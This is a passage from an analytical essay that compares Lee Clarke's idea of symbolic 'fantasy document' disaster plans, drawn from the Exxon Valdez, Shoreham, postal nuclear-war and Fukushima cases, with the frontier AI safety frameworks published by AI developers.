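# Fantasy documents: symbolic disaster plans and the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

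## What is a fantasy document, and what is a frontier safety framework?

A fantasy document is a plan in which an organization promises to control a disaster that it has neither the experience nor the means to control. The term comes from Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, whose book *Mission Improbable* (1999) examines how companies and government agencies prepare for catastrophes. His cases include the US Postal Service's plan to deliver mail after a nuclear war, plans to evacuate Long Island after a reactor accident, and oil companies' plans to collect millions of gallons of crude from the sea. Frontier safety frameworks, which are much newer, are published policies in which developers of the most capable AI models commit to testing those models for severe dangers and applying safeguards. It is fair to ask whether these policies are fantasy documents, but the answer requires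 some care about what Clarke meant.

### Clarke's concept

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Clarke, who had been studying contingency plans for nuclear war, decided to research how organizations had responded to the spill. He told the story in a 2010 essay for his publisher, *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. In the public library of Valdez, a small town, he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack, since the trans-Alaska pipeline ends there and its terminal would make a good target, but none for a large oil spill. Toward the end of the trip, in an Anchorage bar, he told a former oil industry worker what he had found and remarked that the plans "read like fantasy documents". The pipeline company and state and federal agencies did have oil-spill plans,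 at least five in all, and these became one of his main cases.

Clarke had already set out the core of the idea in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, his report on ten days of fieldwork in Alaska in July 1989. He treats contingency plans as symbols that organizations use to signal that they control situations that may be uncontrollable. His later book builds on this, defining a fantasy document as a piece of rhetoric, one of the "tools designed to convince audiences" that an organization deserves to be believed. Two disaster researchers quote this definition in the journal Social Text. The audience can include the organization itself. Brown and Eriksson (2008), in *A plan for (certain) failure*, observe that emergency plans reassure the organizations that write them as well as policy makers and the public.

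Clarke's technical term for these documents is "symbolic plans." He contrasts them with functional plans, or working plans, which can guide people when trouble comes. In a symbolic plan, according to Clarke, officials and experts promise more than they can deliver and substitute wishful thinking for expertise and history.

An electric utility can have both kinds of plan. Storms and floods often cut off its customers' power, so its managers know what such events do and which responses work, and they base their storm plan on that record. Reactor accidents are rare and far harder to handle. According to Guillén (2001), a sociologist at the Wharton School who reviewed Clarke's book, utilities based their nuclear plans on blueprints that had worked for natural disasters. The resulting plan may look as competent as the storm plan, but it lacks any evidence that the borrowed measures would work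 in a reactor accident.

A plan is symbolic when it reassures people but no capacity exists to carry it out. Reassurance alone does not make a plan symbolic, because working plans reassure people too. An airline's emergency procedures, for example, comfort its passengers and also help to save them. One document can contain both working and symbolic parts. Clarke thought parts of the Alaskan plans were "fine models of anticipatory hazard mitigation", although he judged the plans as a whole clearly inadequate for a major spill. Assessing the capacity behind a particular promise is therefore usually more exact than judging a whole document.

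### What the concept leaves out

Clarke thinks planning can work. Guillén points out that the book reviews several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the effects. In an interview with the environmental magazine Grist (2010), after BP's well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, Clarke said that the chemical industry generally plans well and that the airlines are first-rate at it. One reason he gave is that pilots can report hazards to the regulator anonymously and without fear of reprisals. He saw successes even in the oil business, with fairly small spills on enclosed water. His field report adds the examples of nuclear plant operators who train in simulators and Californian high schools that prepare for earthquakes. People in all these settings either rehearse the event or face small versions of it often enough to learn which parts of the plan fail.

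He also does not claim that the people who write symbolic plans must be lying. The *Social Text* article is about Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in 2012. As the storm arrived, the mayor's office pushed the city's Office of Emergency Management aside, and officials barely used the hurricane plan that the agency had spent years preparing. One staff member said that this "tore the gut out of this agency", which suggests that the staff member had believed in the plan. The article concludes that calling a plan a fantasy document does not mean accusing the people who wrote it of hidden motives.

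Clarke is sometimes less charitable. In 2010 he called the oil industry's and the government's show of concern for safety "a huge charade", though he added that they might well believe in it. He also told Grist about a conference of regulators and industry people where his talk had gone down badly. Afterwards, a man quietly told him that he had a point, "but we kind of have to pretend" to have some answer to a big spill. So some of the people involved know they are pretending. The concept covers them as well as sincere planners, because it classifies a plan by the basis for its promises and by how people use it.

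A fantasy document differs from a fraud, in which one party knows the truth and hides it from another. In Alaska, state regulators had approved the oil-spill plans, and Clarke rejected corporate greed as a sufficient explanation because it overlooks everyone else who accepted them. In Guillén's reading of the book, too, symbolic plans come out of conflicts among companies, regulators, local governments, courts, consultants, protest groups and the press. Firing a fraudster may end a fraud, but a new manager who inherits a symbolic plan faces the same demand for a plan and the same lack of means.

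A sound plan can also fail through bad luck, such as a storm that grounds the aircraft or a pump that breaks down. A fantasy document differs in that it would not have worked even on an ordinary day. In 2010 Clarke judged that this was true of plans for large oil spills on open water. He defined success as recovering 20 percent of the oil and said that no response on open water had ever succeeded. A plan can therefore be a fantasy document even if the disaster never happens. Nobody has had to deliver mail after a nuclear war, but in the early 1980s the members of Congress who examined the Postal Service's plan could already ask who would be left to write or read letters. Critics can likewise assess an AI developer's framework before any catastrophe occurs.

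A fantasy document also differs from useless paperwork, which may waste money but persuades no one because nobody reads it or relies on it. Guillén writes that fantasy documents help an organization turn an uncertainty that nobody can measure into a risk that people will accept, and he considers this perhaps the key contribution of Clarke's book. He also criticizes Clarke for wavering over whether such documents leave an organization's daily routines unchanged or make the danger worse by lowering vigilance and weakening prevention. Guillén suspects that they make it worse, but thinks the book does not settle the question. The answer matters because an organization whose plan lowers vigilance would be safer with no plan at all, whereas if routines stay the same, the harm is that people consented on false grounds.

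### The frontier safety framework

"Frontier" AI models are the most capable ones at a given time. A frontier safety framework is a policy that a developer of such models writes about its own products. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed within months with its Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by March 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The policies have different titles, but this report calls them all frameworks.

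In its basic form, a frontier safety framework promises that if a model turns out to be able to do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will take certain precautions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this an "if-then" structure. Its members' frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on AI systems that act autonomously in ways people did not intend or cannot keep up with.

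For biological weapons, for example, the developer's staff and outside experts first work out how someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe, such as how a person with little training might produce a pathogen. They then set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR excerpted in 2025, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, produce or deploy biological weapons. Under the policy, Anthropic would compare what these people could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year.

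Next the developer tests the model. It may have biologists judge the model's answers to questions, or it may run an uplift trial, which measures how much the model helps novices with a task. If the result is below the threshold, the developer can go ahead without extra safeguards. Otherwise it has to apply them to lower the risk from the model. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the model. Others limit what users can get out of the model, through refusals of dangerous requests or monitoring for misuse.

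Once the safeguards are in place, someone still has to decide whether they are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum describes a separate kind of threshold for this decision, based on the risk that remains. If that risk is too high, the developer is supposed to delay the release or stop further development of the model.

Not every framework contained all of this. Of the twelve policies METR compared in March 2025, nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting deployment and seven had conditions for halting development. Of the nine elements METR looked for, only a provision for updating the policy appeared in all twelve. Such a provision is sensible in a field this young, but it also means that developers can rewrite their own promises.

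The public learns the test results mainly from the system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how a developer handles a concern about a model's abilities. The developer sets thresholds, runs tests, designs safeguards and reviews the results internally, then makes what Samadi calls a "selective disclosure" in a system card or a similar report. The same developer thus writes both the framework, which states what it will do, and the system card, which reports what it did.

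### Why compare the two

Clarke began by asking what happens when people must plan for a massive disaster without the benefit of experience. AI developers are close to that position. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, writes that they currently rely on limited evidence when they judge how harm might come about, unlike established industries with historical precedents. Their risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do use often come from consulting experts. The Forum calls the risks of autonomous AI behavior "entirely novel" but grants that weapons and cyber threats have precedents, so developers have less experience to draw on for some parts of a framework than for others.

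The two kinds of document also have similar readers. Regulators in Alaska had the oil-spill plans when they allowed tankers to sail. At Seoul, governments accepted the companies' pledge to write frameworks while they were deciding how far to leave the development of powerful AI to those companies. In both cases, a reader who finds the document convincing has less reason to object.

Most of Clarke's plans describe what an organization will do after a disaster has begun, whereas a framework is largely about prevention. This difference is important because no oil company could recover a large spill from open water, however sincere its managers were, but a developer can always withhold a model it has not yet released. The doubt is whether it would keep a promise to do so if that put it at a disadvantage. Promises that safeguards will hold, or that tests will detect a dangerous ability, are much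 closer to the ones Clarke studied.

Searches up to October 2026 found no study that applies Clarke's concept to frontier safety frameworks, so the comparison appears to be new, and other scholars have yet to check it. Several works come close. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks as a group. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines a single framework and reaches the conclusion in its title. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* is the closest in spirit. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI argues that the leading developers have no adequate strategy against catastrophe and that they communicate in ways that hide the hard problems. Applying Clarke's approach would also mean asking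 why regulators, customers and the public accept such documents.

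## What did the classic plans promise, and what happened?

The oil companies' plan for Alaska can be compared most closely with what happened, because it gave figures for a large spill and one then occurred. The evidence on Shoreham, a nuclear plant on Long Island, comes from two rehearsals. Nobody has ever tested the plan for mail after a nuclear war. A later scholar applied Clarke's term to the Fukushima accident of 2011.

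### Alyeska's plan for Prince William Sound

The Alyeska Pipeline Service Company ran the trans-Alaska pipeline for seven oil companies, including Exxon. Several plans covered oil spills in the region, but Alyeska's dealt most directly with Prince William Sound, and in it the company accepted responsibility for the immediate response. The 1987 edition, which Clarke analyzed in his field report, was 248 pages long, and perhaps two-thirds of those pages were maps and equipment lists. Only two passages described how a response would unfold, one for a spill of 4,000 barrels and the other for a spill of 200,000 barrels (8.4 million gallons).

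State regulators had insisted on the larger scenario. Clarke concludes that Alyeska strongly opposed it. He sees its reluctance in the scenario's text, which begins by calling such a spill "highly unlikely" and gives it two pages of detail. Elsewhere in the plan, Alyeska estimated that the most likely spill from a moving tanker over the terminal's expected 30-year life would be 1,000 barrels. Clarke objects that a spill's likelihood is separate from its severity, so a rare spill can still be terrible.

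In both scenarios Alyeska's planners accounted for all of the oil:

| What would happen to the oil | 4,000-barrel spill | 200,000-barrel spill |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered at sea | 25% | 50% |
| Recovered from the shore | 37.5% | 15% |
| Evaporated | 10% | 15% |
| Dispersed | 25% | 15% |
| Left in the environment | 2.5% | 5% |

The categories do not match perfectly. The 50 percent "recovered at sea" includes oil that crews would wash off the rocks and then skim from the water, and Clarke could not work out how natural dispersion differed from remaining in the environment. But the two kinds of recovery add up to 62.5 percent for the small spill and 65 percent for one fifty times as large, so the planners expected to do slightly better at the much harder job. This fits Clarke's 2010 explanation that they took their assumptions from small spills on fairly enclosed water and hardly changed them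 for the big one. (That essay mentions the 8.4-million-gallon claim just before the figures for the 4,000-barrel spill, so a reader could easily think the 2.5 percent refers to the large spill.) The promised 65 percent is also more than three times Clarke's 20 percent mark for success, which no response on open water had ever reached.

The planners also assumed good weather. In both scenarios the seas were under five feet and the waves under two, currents ran at less than 1.6 knots, and crews could see for at least two miles. The wind was lighter in the large spill (five knots) than in the other scenario (eight knots). The planners expected every message to get through and every agency to understand its part and carry it out on time. "Only a computer model would be better coordinated," Clarke writes. He doesn't fault Alyeska for failing to plan for a true worst case in the Sound, which he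 grants would immobilize everyone, but he expects a realistic plan to include some adverse conditions. He points out that nuclear planners had by then stopped assuming that organizations would respond to a reactor accident without confusion.

The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground shortly after midnight on March 24, 1989, and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil, 30 percent more than in Alyeska's scenario for a large spill. State officials boarded the ship within hours. One of them used its radio telephone to wake Alyeska's president, who allegedly didn't believe the news and went back to sleep.

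The plan called for crews to surround the leaking oil with boom, a floating barrier, and for aircraft to spray dispersants, chemicals that break oil into fine particles. In its scenario for a large spill, booms and skimmers would be on site within two and a half to five hours. But Alyeska's only barge that could take boom to the ship was due for replacement, and its 7,000 feet of boom were not on board. Reloading the boom delayed the barge by ten hours. The company's full emergency crew took at least 14 hours to arrive, and another 21 hours passed before the ship had a boom around it.

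The shortage of dispersant was worse. According to Clarke, an effective response needed nearly 500,000 gallons, and only 4,000 were on hand. On the third day, winds of 70 miles per hour, about twelve times the speed in the large scenario, made it unsafe for boats and aircraft to reach the tanker. By the end of the second week, oil had reached almost 1,100 miles of shoreline.

Exxon's shipping subsidiary said that the accident was "worse than our worst-case scenarios". The spill was also larger than the worst case in Alyeska's plan. But oil officials had acknowledged, when they testified to Congress about building the pipeline, that accidents were bound to happen, and the industry knew to expect at least one spill of more than 7.5 million gallons somewhere in the world each year. The state's inquiry, the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), described the wreck as the catastrophe that people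 around the Sound had dreaded since the late 1960s, though many had come to discount it.

### A bad plan or a bad response?

Many people in Alaska thought, with some good evidence, that the strategy was basically sound and that the organizations had carried it out badly. The weather was as good as the planners had assumed. The water was "as calm as glass" for the first two days, and some believed that crews could have contained the oil in that time. Many also considered dispersants the most important tool and blamed organizational chaos for the failure to use them promptly. One official told Clarke that it was as if the pilot of a 737 had lost an engine and radioed the head of the airline to ask what to do.

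Clarke accepts that this view is partly right, but he rejects it as the main explanation. More decisive managers would still have had only 4,000 gallons of dispersant. He also doubts that any amount of boom could have held such a large and fast-growing slick with the technology of the time. He denies that the chaos came from a lack of organization, because the plans already assigned tasks to more than a dozen organizations and provided for a joint body, the Regional Response Team, to bring them together. In his view, large organizations handle routine tasks well but rare ones badly, so a plan that works only if a dozen of them act in perfect concert during a rare disaster is a bad plan, even if each step makes sense.

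The dispersant argument is open to an obvious reply. Alyeska could have bought more, so the shortage might count as poor execution too. Internal documents that a congressional subcommittee later obtained help here. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), James Woodle, Alyeska's marine superintendent at Valdez, wrote to the company's president in 1984 that there was serious doubt whether it could contain and clean up a medium or large spill. In 1988 a briefing document by Theo Polasek, its vice president of operations, ruled out a fast response even to the middle of the Sound. Yet in its plan, Alyeska assured regulators that cleaning up 100,000 barrels would take less than 48 hours. (This is hard to square with the two months that the planners allowed for 4,000 barrels, so the two estimates may refer to different parts of the work.)

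Senior managers therefore had warnings, years before the accident, that their crews could not do what the plan promised, even if everyone did their job. This is strong evidence against the view that the plan was sound and failed only because it was carried out badly that night. However, both men were writing about the equipment the company had at the time. Their warnings establish that Alyeska had not paid for the capacity it claimed, but not whether any amount of money could have bought it. On that question, Clarke relies on his judgment about boom and on the poor record of responses to other large spills.

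One episode gives the rival view more support than Clarke allows. In the 4,000-barrel scenario, crews would put boom across Sawmill Bay, the site of an important salmon hatchery, within six hours. After the real spill, no major organization put boom there for several days, although fishers from the town of Cordova asked first Exxon and then the state's environmental agency. The fishers eventually pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay. Clarke sees this as proof that officials' own organizations immobilized them, and he may be right. But it also means that protecting a single bay was possible. Nobody kept the plan's promise to do so, but the promise was reasonable, unlike the one to recover half of a huge slick at sea.

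The state's environmental agency and the federal Bureau of Land Management both approved the plan. Polasek (1989), in *Statement of Theo L. Polasek*, told the Alaska Oil Spill Commission that these approvals "were not idle exercises" and that everyone who reviewed the plan knew a spill of 4,000 barrels would put oil on the shore even in ideal conditions. The plan did estimate that 1,600 of those barrels would reach land, but also that crews would recover 1,500 of them, or 94 percent. The regulators therefore knew that oil would come ashore, but accepted Alyeska's claim that nearly all of it could be removed. Dennis Kelso, who headed the state agency, said after the spill that regulators had "placed too much trust in industry".

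### The Shoreham evacuation plan

Clarke examined the Shoreham nuclear plant in *Prosaic Organizational Failure*, a 1996 article written with Charles Perrow, a sociologist best known for arguing that complex technologies make some accidents inevitable. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) had built the plant on Long Island's north shore. To run it at full power, LILCO needed a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which required an emergency plan for the surrounding area.

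Local governments normally take charge of such planning. According to GAO's *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning*, a review by Congress's audit office, Suffolk County and New York State refused, arguing that local conditions made effective emergency planning impossible. LILCO then wrote the plan itself and set up a response organization of its employees and contractors. No applicant for a reactor license had done this before, according to the *Initial Decision* (1988) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress had authorized the NRC to consider plans that a utility submitted without government help, and in 1986 the NRC ruled that it had to consider them.

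LILCO's plan assumed that an electric company's staff could do the work of police officers and county officials. The plan included 89 sirens to warn the public. If one failed, drivers with loudspeakers would cover the affected streets. Traffic guides would stand along the evacuation routes, road crews would clear obstructions, and a news center would keep the public informed.

Success also depended on people the company could not direct. As Guillén summarizes Clarke's argument, moving hundreds of thousands of people off a crowded island takes a long time even if they all cooperate, and planners can't assume that emergency workers will stay at their posts when their own families are in danger.

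Even rehearsing the plan required a court case. Suffolk County had made it a crime to take part in a test that simulated the roles of county officials. A federal court struck down the law on February 10, 1986 (*Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1986), and the exercise went ahead three days later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had asked for as full an exercise as was "feasible and lawful", reasoning that even a partial one could show how much the state and county restrictions limited the plan.

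The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) observed the exercise and found serious problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FEMA Post Exercise Report for Shoreham Emergency Exercise of February 13, 1986* (1986) lists deficiencies including a delay in dealing with a simulated traffic obstruction and a lack of copying machines at the news center, so reporters did not get printed copies of the emergency broadcasts.

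FEMA also tested the response to a siren failure in each of three areas. The drivers took 70 minutes in one area and 78 in another, and in the third they had covered only about half of their route after 90 minutes. The plant's opponents argued that federal guidance allowed 45 minutes, while LILCO denied that any time limit existed. FEMA called the times excessive but classified them as a problem that did not affect public health and safety.

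In February 1988, after hearing 34 witnesses, a licensing board of three NRC judges ruled that the exercise had revealed "fundamental flaws" in the plan, and that LILCO could not have a full-power license until it corrected them. Some concerned training and the slow dispatch of traffic guides, but most were failures of communication. Communication had broken down within the response organization, the public had received confusing and conflicting information, and the press had received false information. FEMA had not given an overall verdict because LILCO's legal authority to carry out the plan was in dispute, but its witnesses testified that the verdict would have been negative.

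At the hearing, LILCO made an argument much like the one in Alaska. It maintained that a flaw was fundamental only if it lay in how the plan was conceived, and that problems readily fixed with more training or new equipment should not count. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's judges agreed that isolated mistakes on the day of an exercise were not fundamental flaws, but they rejected the rest of the argument. Their test was whether there was reasonable assurance that the public could be protected. How easily LILCO could fix a problem affected only how much work it had left to do. By that standard, Alyeska's missing dispersant would have been a flaw in its plan, whatever the reason for the shortage.

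LILCO did fix many of the problems. It held a second exercise in June 1988, with objectives that it had drafted and federal officials had reviewed. This time FEMA found no deficiencies, although some areas still needed correction. But rising costs and growing opposition still forced LILCO to give up the plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*. The company had spent 22 years and more than $5 billion on a reactor that never supplied electricity, and the state spent nearly $1 billion decommissioning it.

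This makes Shoreham a less clear-cut case than Alaska. LILCO went from a failed exercise to one without deficiencies in a little over two years, which would be unlikely if the plan had been only wishful thinking. The company evidently could learn to pass messages and send out traffic guides. But such exercises test the organization that runs them, and residents do not take part. The exercise could not show how many residents would follow the electric company's instructions, or how many of its employees would report for work after a real release of radiation. LILCO's central promise, that it could get people out in time, was still untested when the plant closed.

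### Mail after a nuclear war

The Postal Service's nuclear plans grew out of President Truman's 1952 order that every federal agency prepare to keep its essential functions going in an emergency. According to the U.S. Postal Service's *The Postal Service’s Role in Civil Defense during the Cold War*, every postal manager drew up a list of successors in case of death or isolation. In 1956 the department put civil defense decals on 25,000 trucks, which were to double as ambulances. In 1959 it sent every post office a carton of emergency change-of-address cards for people displaced by an attack, along with cards for survivors to tell relatives they were safe. By the end of 1964 about 1,500 postal buildings had become fallout shelters with room for 1.3 million people.

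The version Congress examined in 1982 was a 16-chapter manual from December 1981. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (2)* (1982), it provided for calling up retired mail carriers and screening packages for radioactivity. Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons called such planning silly and dangerous, presumably because it made nuclear war sound manageable. At a House hearing, the Postal Service's civil defense coordinator, Ralph Jusell, testified that "Those that are left will get their mail." Time's *Americana* reported that first-class mail would keep its priority even if survivors ran out of stamps, while special services such as express and registered mail would stop for a while.

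Parts of this program worked. About 1,500 postal employees belonged to an amateur radio network for use if the telephones failed, and they kept in practice by relaying everyday messages. One woman in Michigan relayed as many as 184 in a month, mostly from servicemen writing home. A list of successors is also useful in any emergency that kills or cuts off a manager. Other parts decayed, and by 1977 tests indicated that the food and medicine in the shelters had probably become unsafe to consume. Nobody ever used the change-of-address cards, but they outlasted almost everything else in the program. The Postal Service kept updating them and had them in stock until 2018.

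A change-of-address card works when a family moves because the sorting offices, the carriers and the new house are all in place. After a large nuclear attack they might not be. Clarke calls such a claimed likeness between a familiar problem and an unprecedented one an "affinity". The affinity is more plausible for a limited attack, since millions of people displaced by a few bombs on remote military targets might have needed their mail forwarded. The plan becomes a fantasy when officials offer the same cards as an answer to a full-scale war.

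### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake and a 15-meter tsunami struck Japan's northeast coast. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant lost power, its backup generators failed and its cooling systems stopped. Three reactors melted down within 80 hours, according to *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*, and about 80,000 people had to leave the area within 20 kilometers of the plant.

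Japan had rules for a nuclear emergency and had assigned responsibilities to many authorities. In *After Fukushima*, the political scientist Paul ’t Hart uses Clarke's term, fantasy documents, for the plans behind these arrangements. He summarizes their logic in three steps: Japan is not the United States or Russia, so nothing will happen; if something does happen, the operator will contain it on the site; and there is therefore no need to plan for containment failing.

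Alyeska's planners in Alaska did write about a large spill but promised far too much, whereas in Japan, according to ’t Hart, confidence in prevention and containment became a reason not to plan for the larger disaster at all. When that disaster came, the government was running separate systems for nuclear incidents and ordinary emergencies. Each had its own chain of command, vocabulary and practices, which severely hampered the response.

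But his evidence is thinner than Clarke's. The three steps are his own paraphrase of how the planners seemed to think, and he quotes no plan that contains them. His essay is a broad reflection prompted by the official inquiries, whereas Clarke cites Alyeska's text page by page. Earthquake damage would also have disrupted the response under any plan. ’t Hart does see benefits in emergency planning. He writes that, done properly, it builds networks among the people who will have to work together and helps them get started. He thinks the danger lies in valuing the document too highly, which gives policymakers and emergency workers a false sense of security.

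### What the cases have in common

In each case, the planners assumed away the hardest part of the problem. Alyeska's scenarios had mild weather and no confusion. LILCO's plan depended on residents and employees behaving as the company needed them to. The postal planners assumed that enough of the country would survive for mail to be delivered, and the Japanese authorities expected to contain any accident on site. Each organization was also competent at a related task, such as handling small spills or delivering the daily mail, which made its larger claim easier to believe.

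The plans differed in how well they persuaded people. Alaska's regulators approved Alyeska's plan. On Long Island, the county and the state rejected LILCO's plan for Shoreham from the start and fought it for years, and in Washington, members of Congress openly questioned the postal plan. So a fantasy document can fail to convince its audience. Shoreham suggests that this is more likely when opponents have legal standing and money for lawyers, since the hearings forced LILCO to defend its plan line by line. Alyeska faced no comparable examination until after the spill.

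These cases are not a random sample of disaster plans. Clarke wrote in 1989 that he concentrated on failures because people usually learn more from criticism than from praise. He also wrote that organizations are generally better than most others at predicting the future. His book covers a dozen or so cases of fantasy planning, according to Guillén. These are enough to establish that such plans exist and to describe them, but not to estimate what share of all emergency plans they make up.

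Perrow, one of the two scholars who made the Shoreham case well known, had taken a side in the dispute. *Charles Perrow CV* lists consulting work and testimony for the Suffolk County Legislature in 1986, to help it oppose the plant. The main findings about the plan come from FEMA's observers and the NRC's judges, so they do not depend on him.

Outsiders also see a biased sample of plans. Alyeska's internal warnings became public because a congressional subcommittee obtained them after the spill, and the record on Shoreham runs to thousands of pages because the plant's opponents went to court. A researcher would find much less about an equally hollow plan if no one had challenged it and the disaster had not yet happened.

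## Why do organizations write plans they cannot carry out?

Alyeska's staff had warned senior managers that the company could not clean up a large spill, and the managers could have told the regulators. Clarke told Grist in 2010 that companies in this position keep quiet for mostly political reasons. A company that wrote an honest worst-case plan for the open sea would have to admit that nobody could do much, and this would create "a big political opportunity for somebody". Regulators are under similar pressure. Clarke asks which oil executive or official could say at a press conference that big spills are a risk of doing business. Because the country wants the oil, executives and officials all have a reason to treat the risk as controllable.

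That explains why people might want such a plan, but not how planners produce one that others find believable, or why planners often believe it themselves.

### From uncertainty to acceptable risk

Risk has a narrower meaning in this literature than in everyday speech. In the introduction to *Entanglements in World Politics*, Katzenstein (2025) uses "risk" for events that people know well or can judge confidently, and whose probabilities they can calculate. He argues that political analysis tends to focus on controllable risk and avoid uncertainty. An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will crash their cars next year, but nobody can estimate in this way how well a country would function after a nuclear war.

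Officials find it hard to approve an activity if they have no idea how bad the worst outcome would be. Planners get around this by choosing a scenario, describing a response and estimating how much harm would remain. Alyeska's planners, for example, wrote that 5 percent of a 200,000-barrel spill would remain in the environment. Whether or not that figure has any basis, a regulator can use it to decide if 10,000 barrels of leftover oil would be acceptable in return for a pipeline. Nobody could make that decision if the company had written that it didn't know how much oil would be left.

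People often measure a risk by multiplying the probability of an accident by the harm it would do, so a planner can make a risk look small by playing down either one. Alyeska called a large spill highly unlikely. Clarke noticed in his 1989 field report that the US Department of Energy took the opposite approach to shipments of radioactive waste to Nevada. It acknowledged that accidents would happen but claimed that the consequences would be trivial, and he suspected that it hoped to gain credibility through the admission.

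This account fits nuclear war better than it fits oil spills. Clarke himself stresses that the oil industry knew roughly how many large spills to expect each year, and that insurers set their premiums partly from scenarios of groundings. The frequency of spills was therefore already a risk in Katzenstein's sense. The weak point was the estimate of how much spilled oil could be recovered. Alyeska's planners forecast a high recovery rate despite a discouraging record, which is harder to excuse than guessing where no record exists.

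### Borrowing confidence from a familiar problem

Planners often take the numbers in a scenario from a familiar problem that they claim is similar. They also carry over the methods that worked on that problem and their confidence in those methods. In his summary of the book, Clarke writes that experts have to reconstruct history to show that they have the right knowledge and experience for the job.

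An electric utility that plans for a reactor accident as it would for a storm is right that both require road crews, telephone lists and messages to the public. But the comparison fails once the crews' own families are downwind. The comparison between small and large oil spills fails for a physical reason. A small spill on enclosed water stays still, Clarke told Grist, whereas a large slick on the open sea keeps spreading while the crews are on their way.

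Organizations also draw credibility for their plans from their record of running the technology. Guillén pointed out in 2001 that companies knew how to build and operate huge tankers, but techniques for cleaning up a spill were still primitive. A company that has moved oil safely for years may seem able to clean up a spill too.

Everyone relies on affinities. Clarke writes that all expectations about the future, except in dreams and madness, extrapolate from the present. A pilot who practices for an engine fire in a simulator relies on an affinity between the simulator and the aircraft, but engineers have checked that affinity against data from real flights. Nobody had checked the affinities in Clarke's cases this way.

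### Plans with many authors

Oil companies model worst cases "when they're required to do it", Clarke told Grist. The resulting plans often do more to satisfy the requirement than to address the hazard. In Alaska, Alyeska reluctantly wrote two pages on the large-spill scenario that regulators had insisted on, and got its approval. Both sides acted sensibly from their own positions, but the plan they produced promised a response that nobody could carry out.

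Opponents of a technology can make a plan less realistic without meaning to. When the county and the state refused to take part in planning for Shoreham, the utility had to assign police work to its own employees. The resulting plan rested on weaker assumptions than one the police had agreed to carry out.

Clarke kept hearing the word "complacent" in about twenty interviews in Alaska. He concludes that the complacency was collective and extended far beyond the oil companies. The Coast Guard, for example, had steadily reduced its ability to monitor ships passing through the Valdez Arm, the stretch of water that leads to the port.

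Still, any executive who read the warnings inside Alyeska and let the cleanup claims stand was not simply caught up in a process.

### Three barriers to foresight

In the field report, Clarke also asks why so many competent people failed to see the gap. He names three barriers, which he calls professional heuristics, over-organization and spurious consensus.

Psychologists had studied heuristics, or mental shortcuts, mostly in the general public, but Clarke argues that experts rely on them too, and that a shortcut shared by a whole profession can become its worldview. In Alaska he found a "disqualification heuristic", by which people filter out bad news and pay attention to good news. Clyde Robbins, a Coast Guard vice-admiral, said "That's impossible" when he heard about the *Exxon Valdez*. The good news was that the pipeline had operated for 12 years without a catastrophic spill, but this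 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of such a spill were one in twenty each year, 12 years without one would still be slightly more likely than not (0.95 to the power of 12 is about 0.54).

The same heuristic can exclude critics. At the 1977 licensing hearings for the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown two years later, 55 experts testified in its favor, while the environmental groups that opposed it could call only one. Clarke contrasts this with air safety inspectors, who welcome even inaccurate reports because they may reveal a failure nobody has thought of.

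Clarke uses "over-organization" to mean that organizations build routines for their ordinary work, and that these routines make them inflexible elsewhere. His university, which had 35,000 undergraduates, could find parking for most of its members, but getting a refund for an overpayment took more effort than the refund was worth. Exxon was well prepared to explore the Arctic and influence politics, but much less prepared for a crisis. Clarke admits that a strong form of this thesis would be an overstatement, and one of his own examples fits it poorly. In 1984 a truck spilled Navy torpedoes near Denver, and the city needed nine hours to find out how to respond. He blames this partly on unclear jurisdictions, which is a lack of organization. His argument about routines is sounder, because an agency that has never practiced for an event has no routine for it, however many other agencies are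 involved.

A spurious consensus arises when an organization assumes that outsiders share its view of a risk. Public discussion of Alaskan oil dealt with jobs and tax revenue, and oil came to supply 85 percent of the state government's budget. According to Clarke, the public never seriously debated the risk of tanker spills, and the organizations took the lack of opposition for consent. He hypothesizes that the more organizations control the terms of a debate early on, the fiercer the opposition will be later. His example is Nevada, which Congress chose in 1987 as the only candidate site for the country's nuclear waste, offering compensation if the state gave up its veto. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and he suspects that the real relationship is more complicated.

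### Documents that let work begin

A plan can also matter when nobody thinks much about it, because a company may need one before it can start work. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, call a document with this function an "enabling device". For instance, a contract may forbid a builder to start until someone has submitted a risk assessment. This is a problem only if the builder can start by submitting the document without having dealt with the hazards.

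They argue that highly symbolic documents of this kind have four effects:

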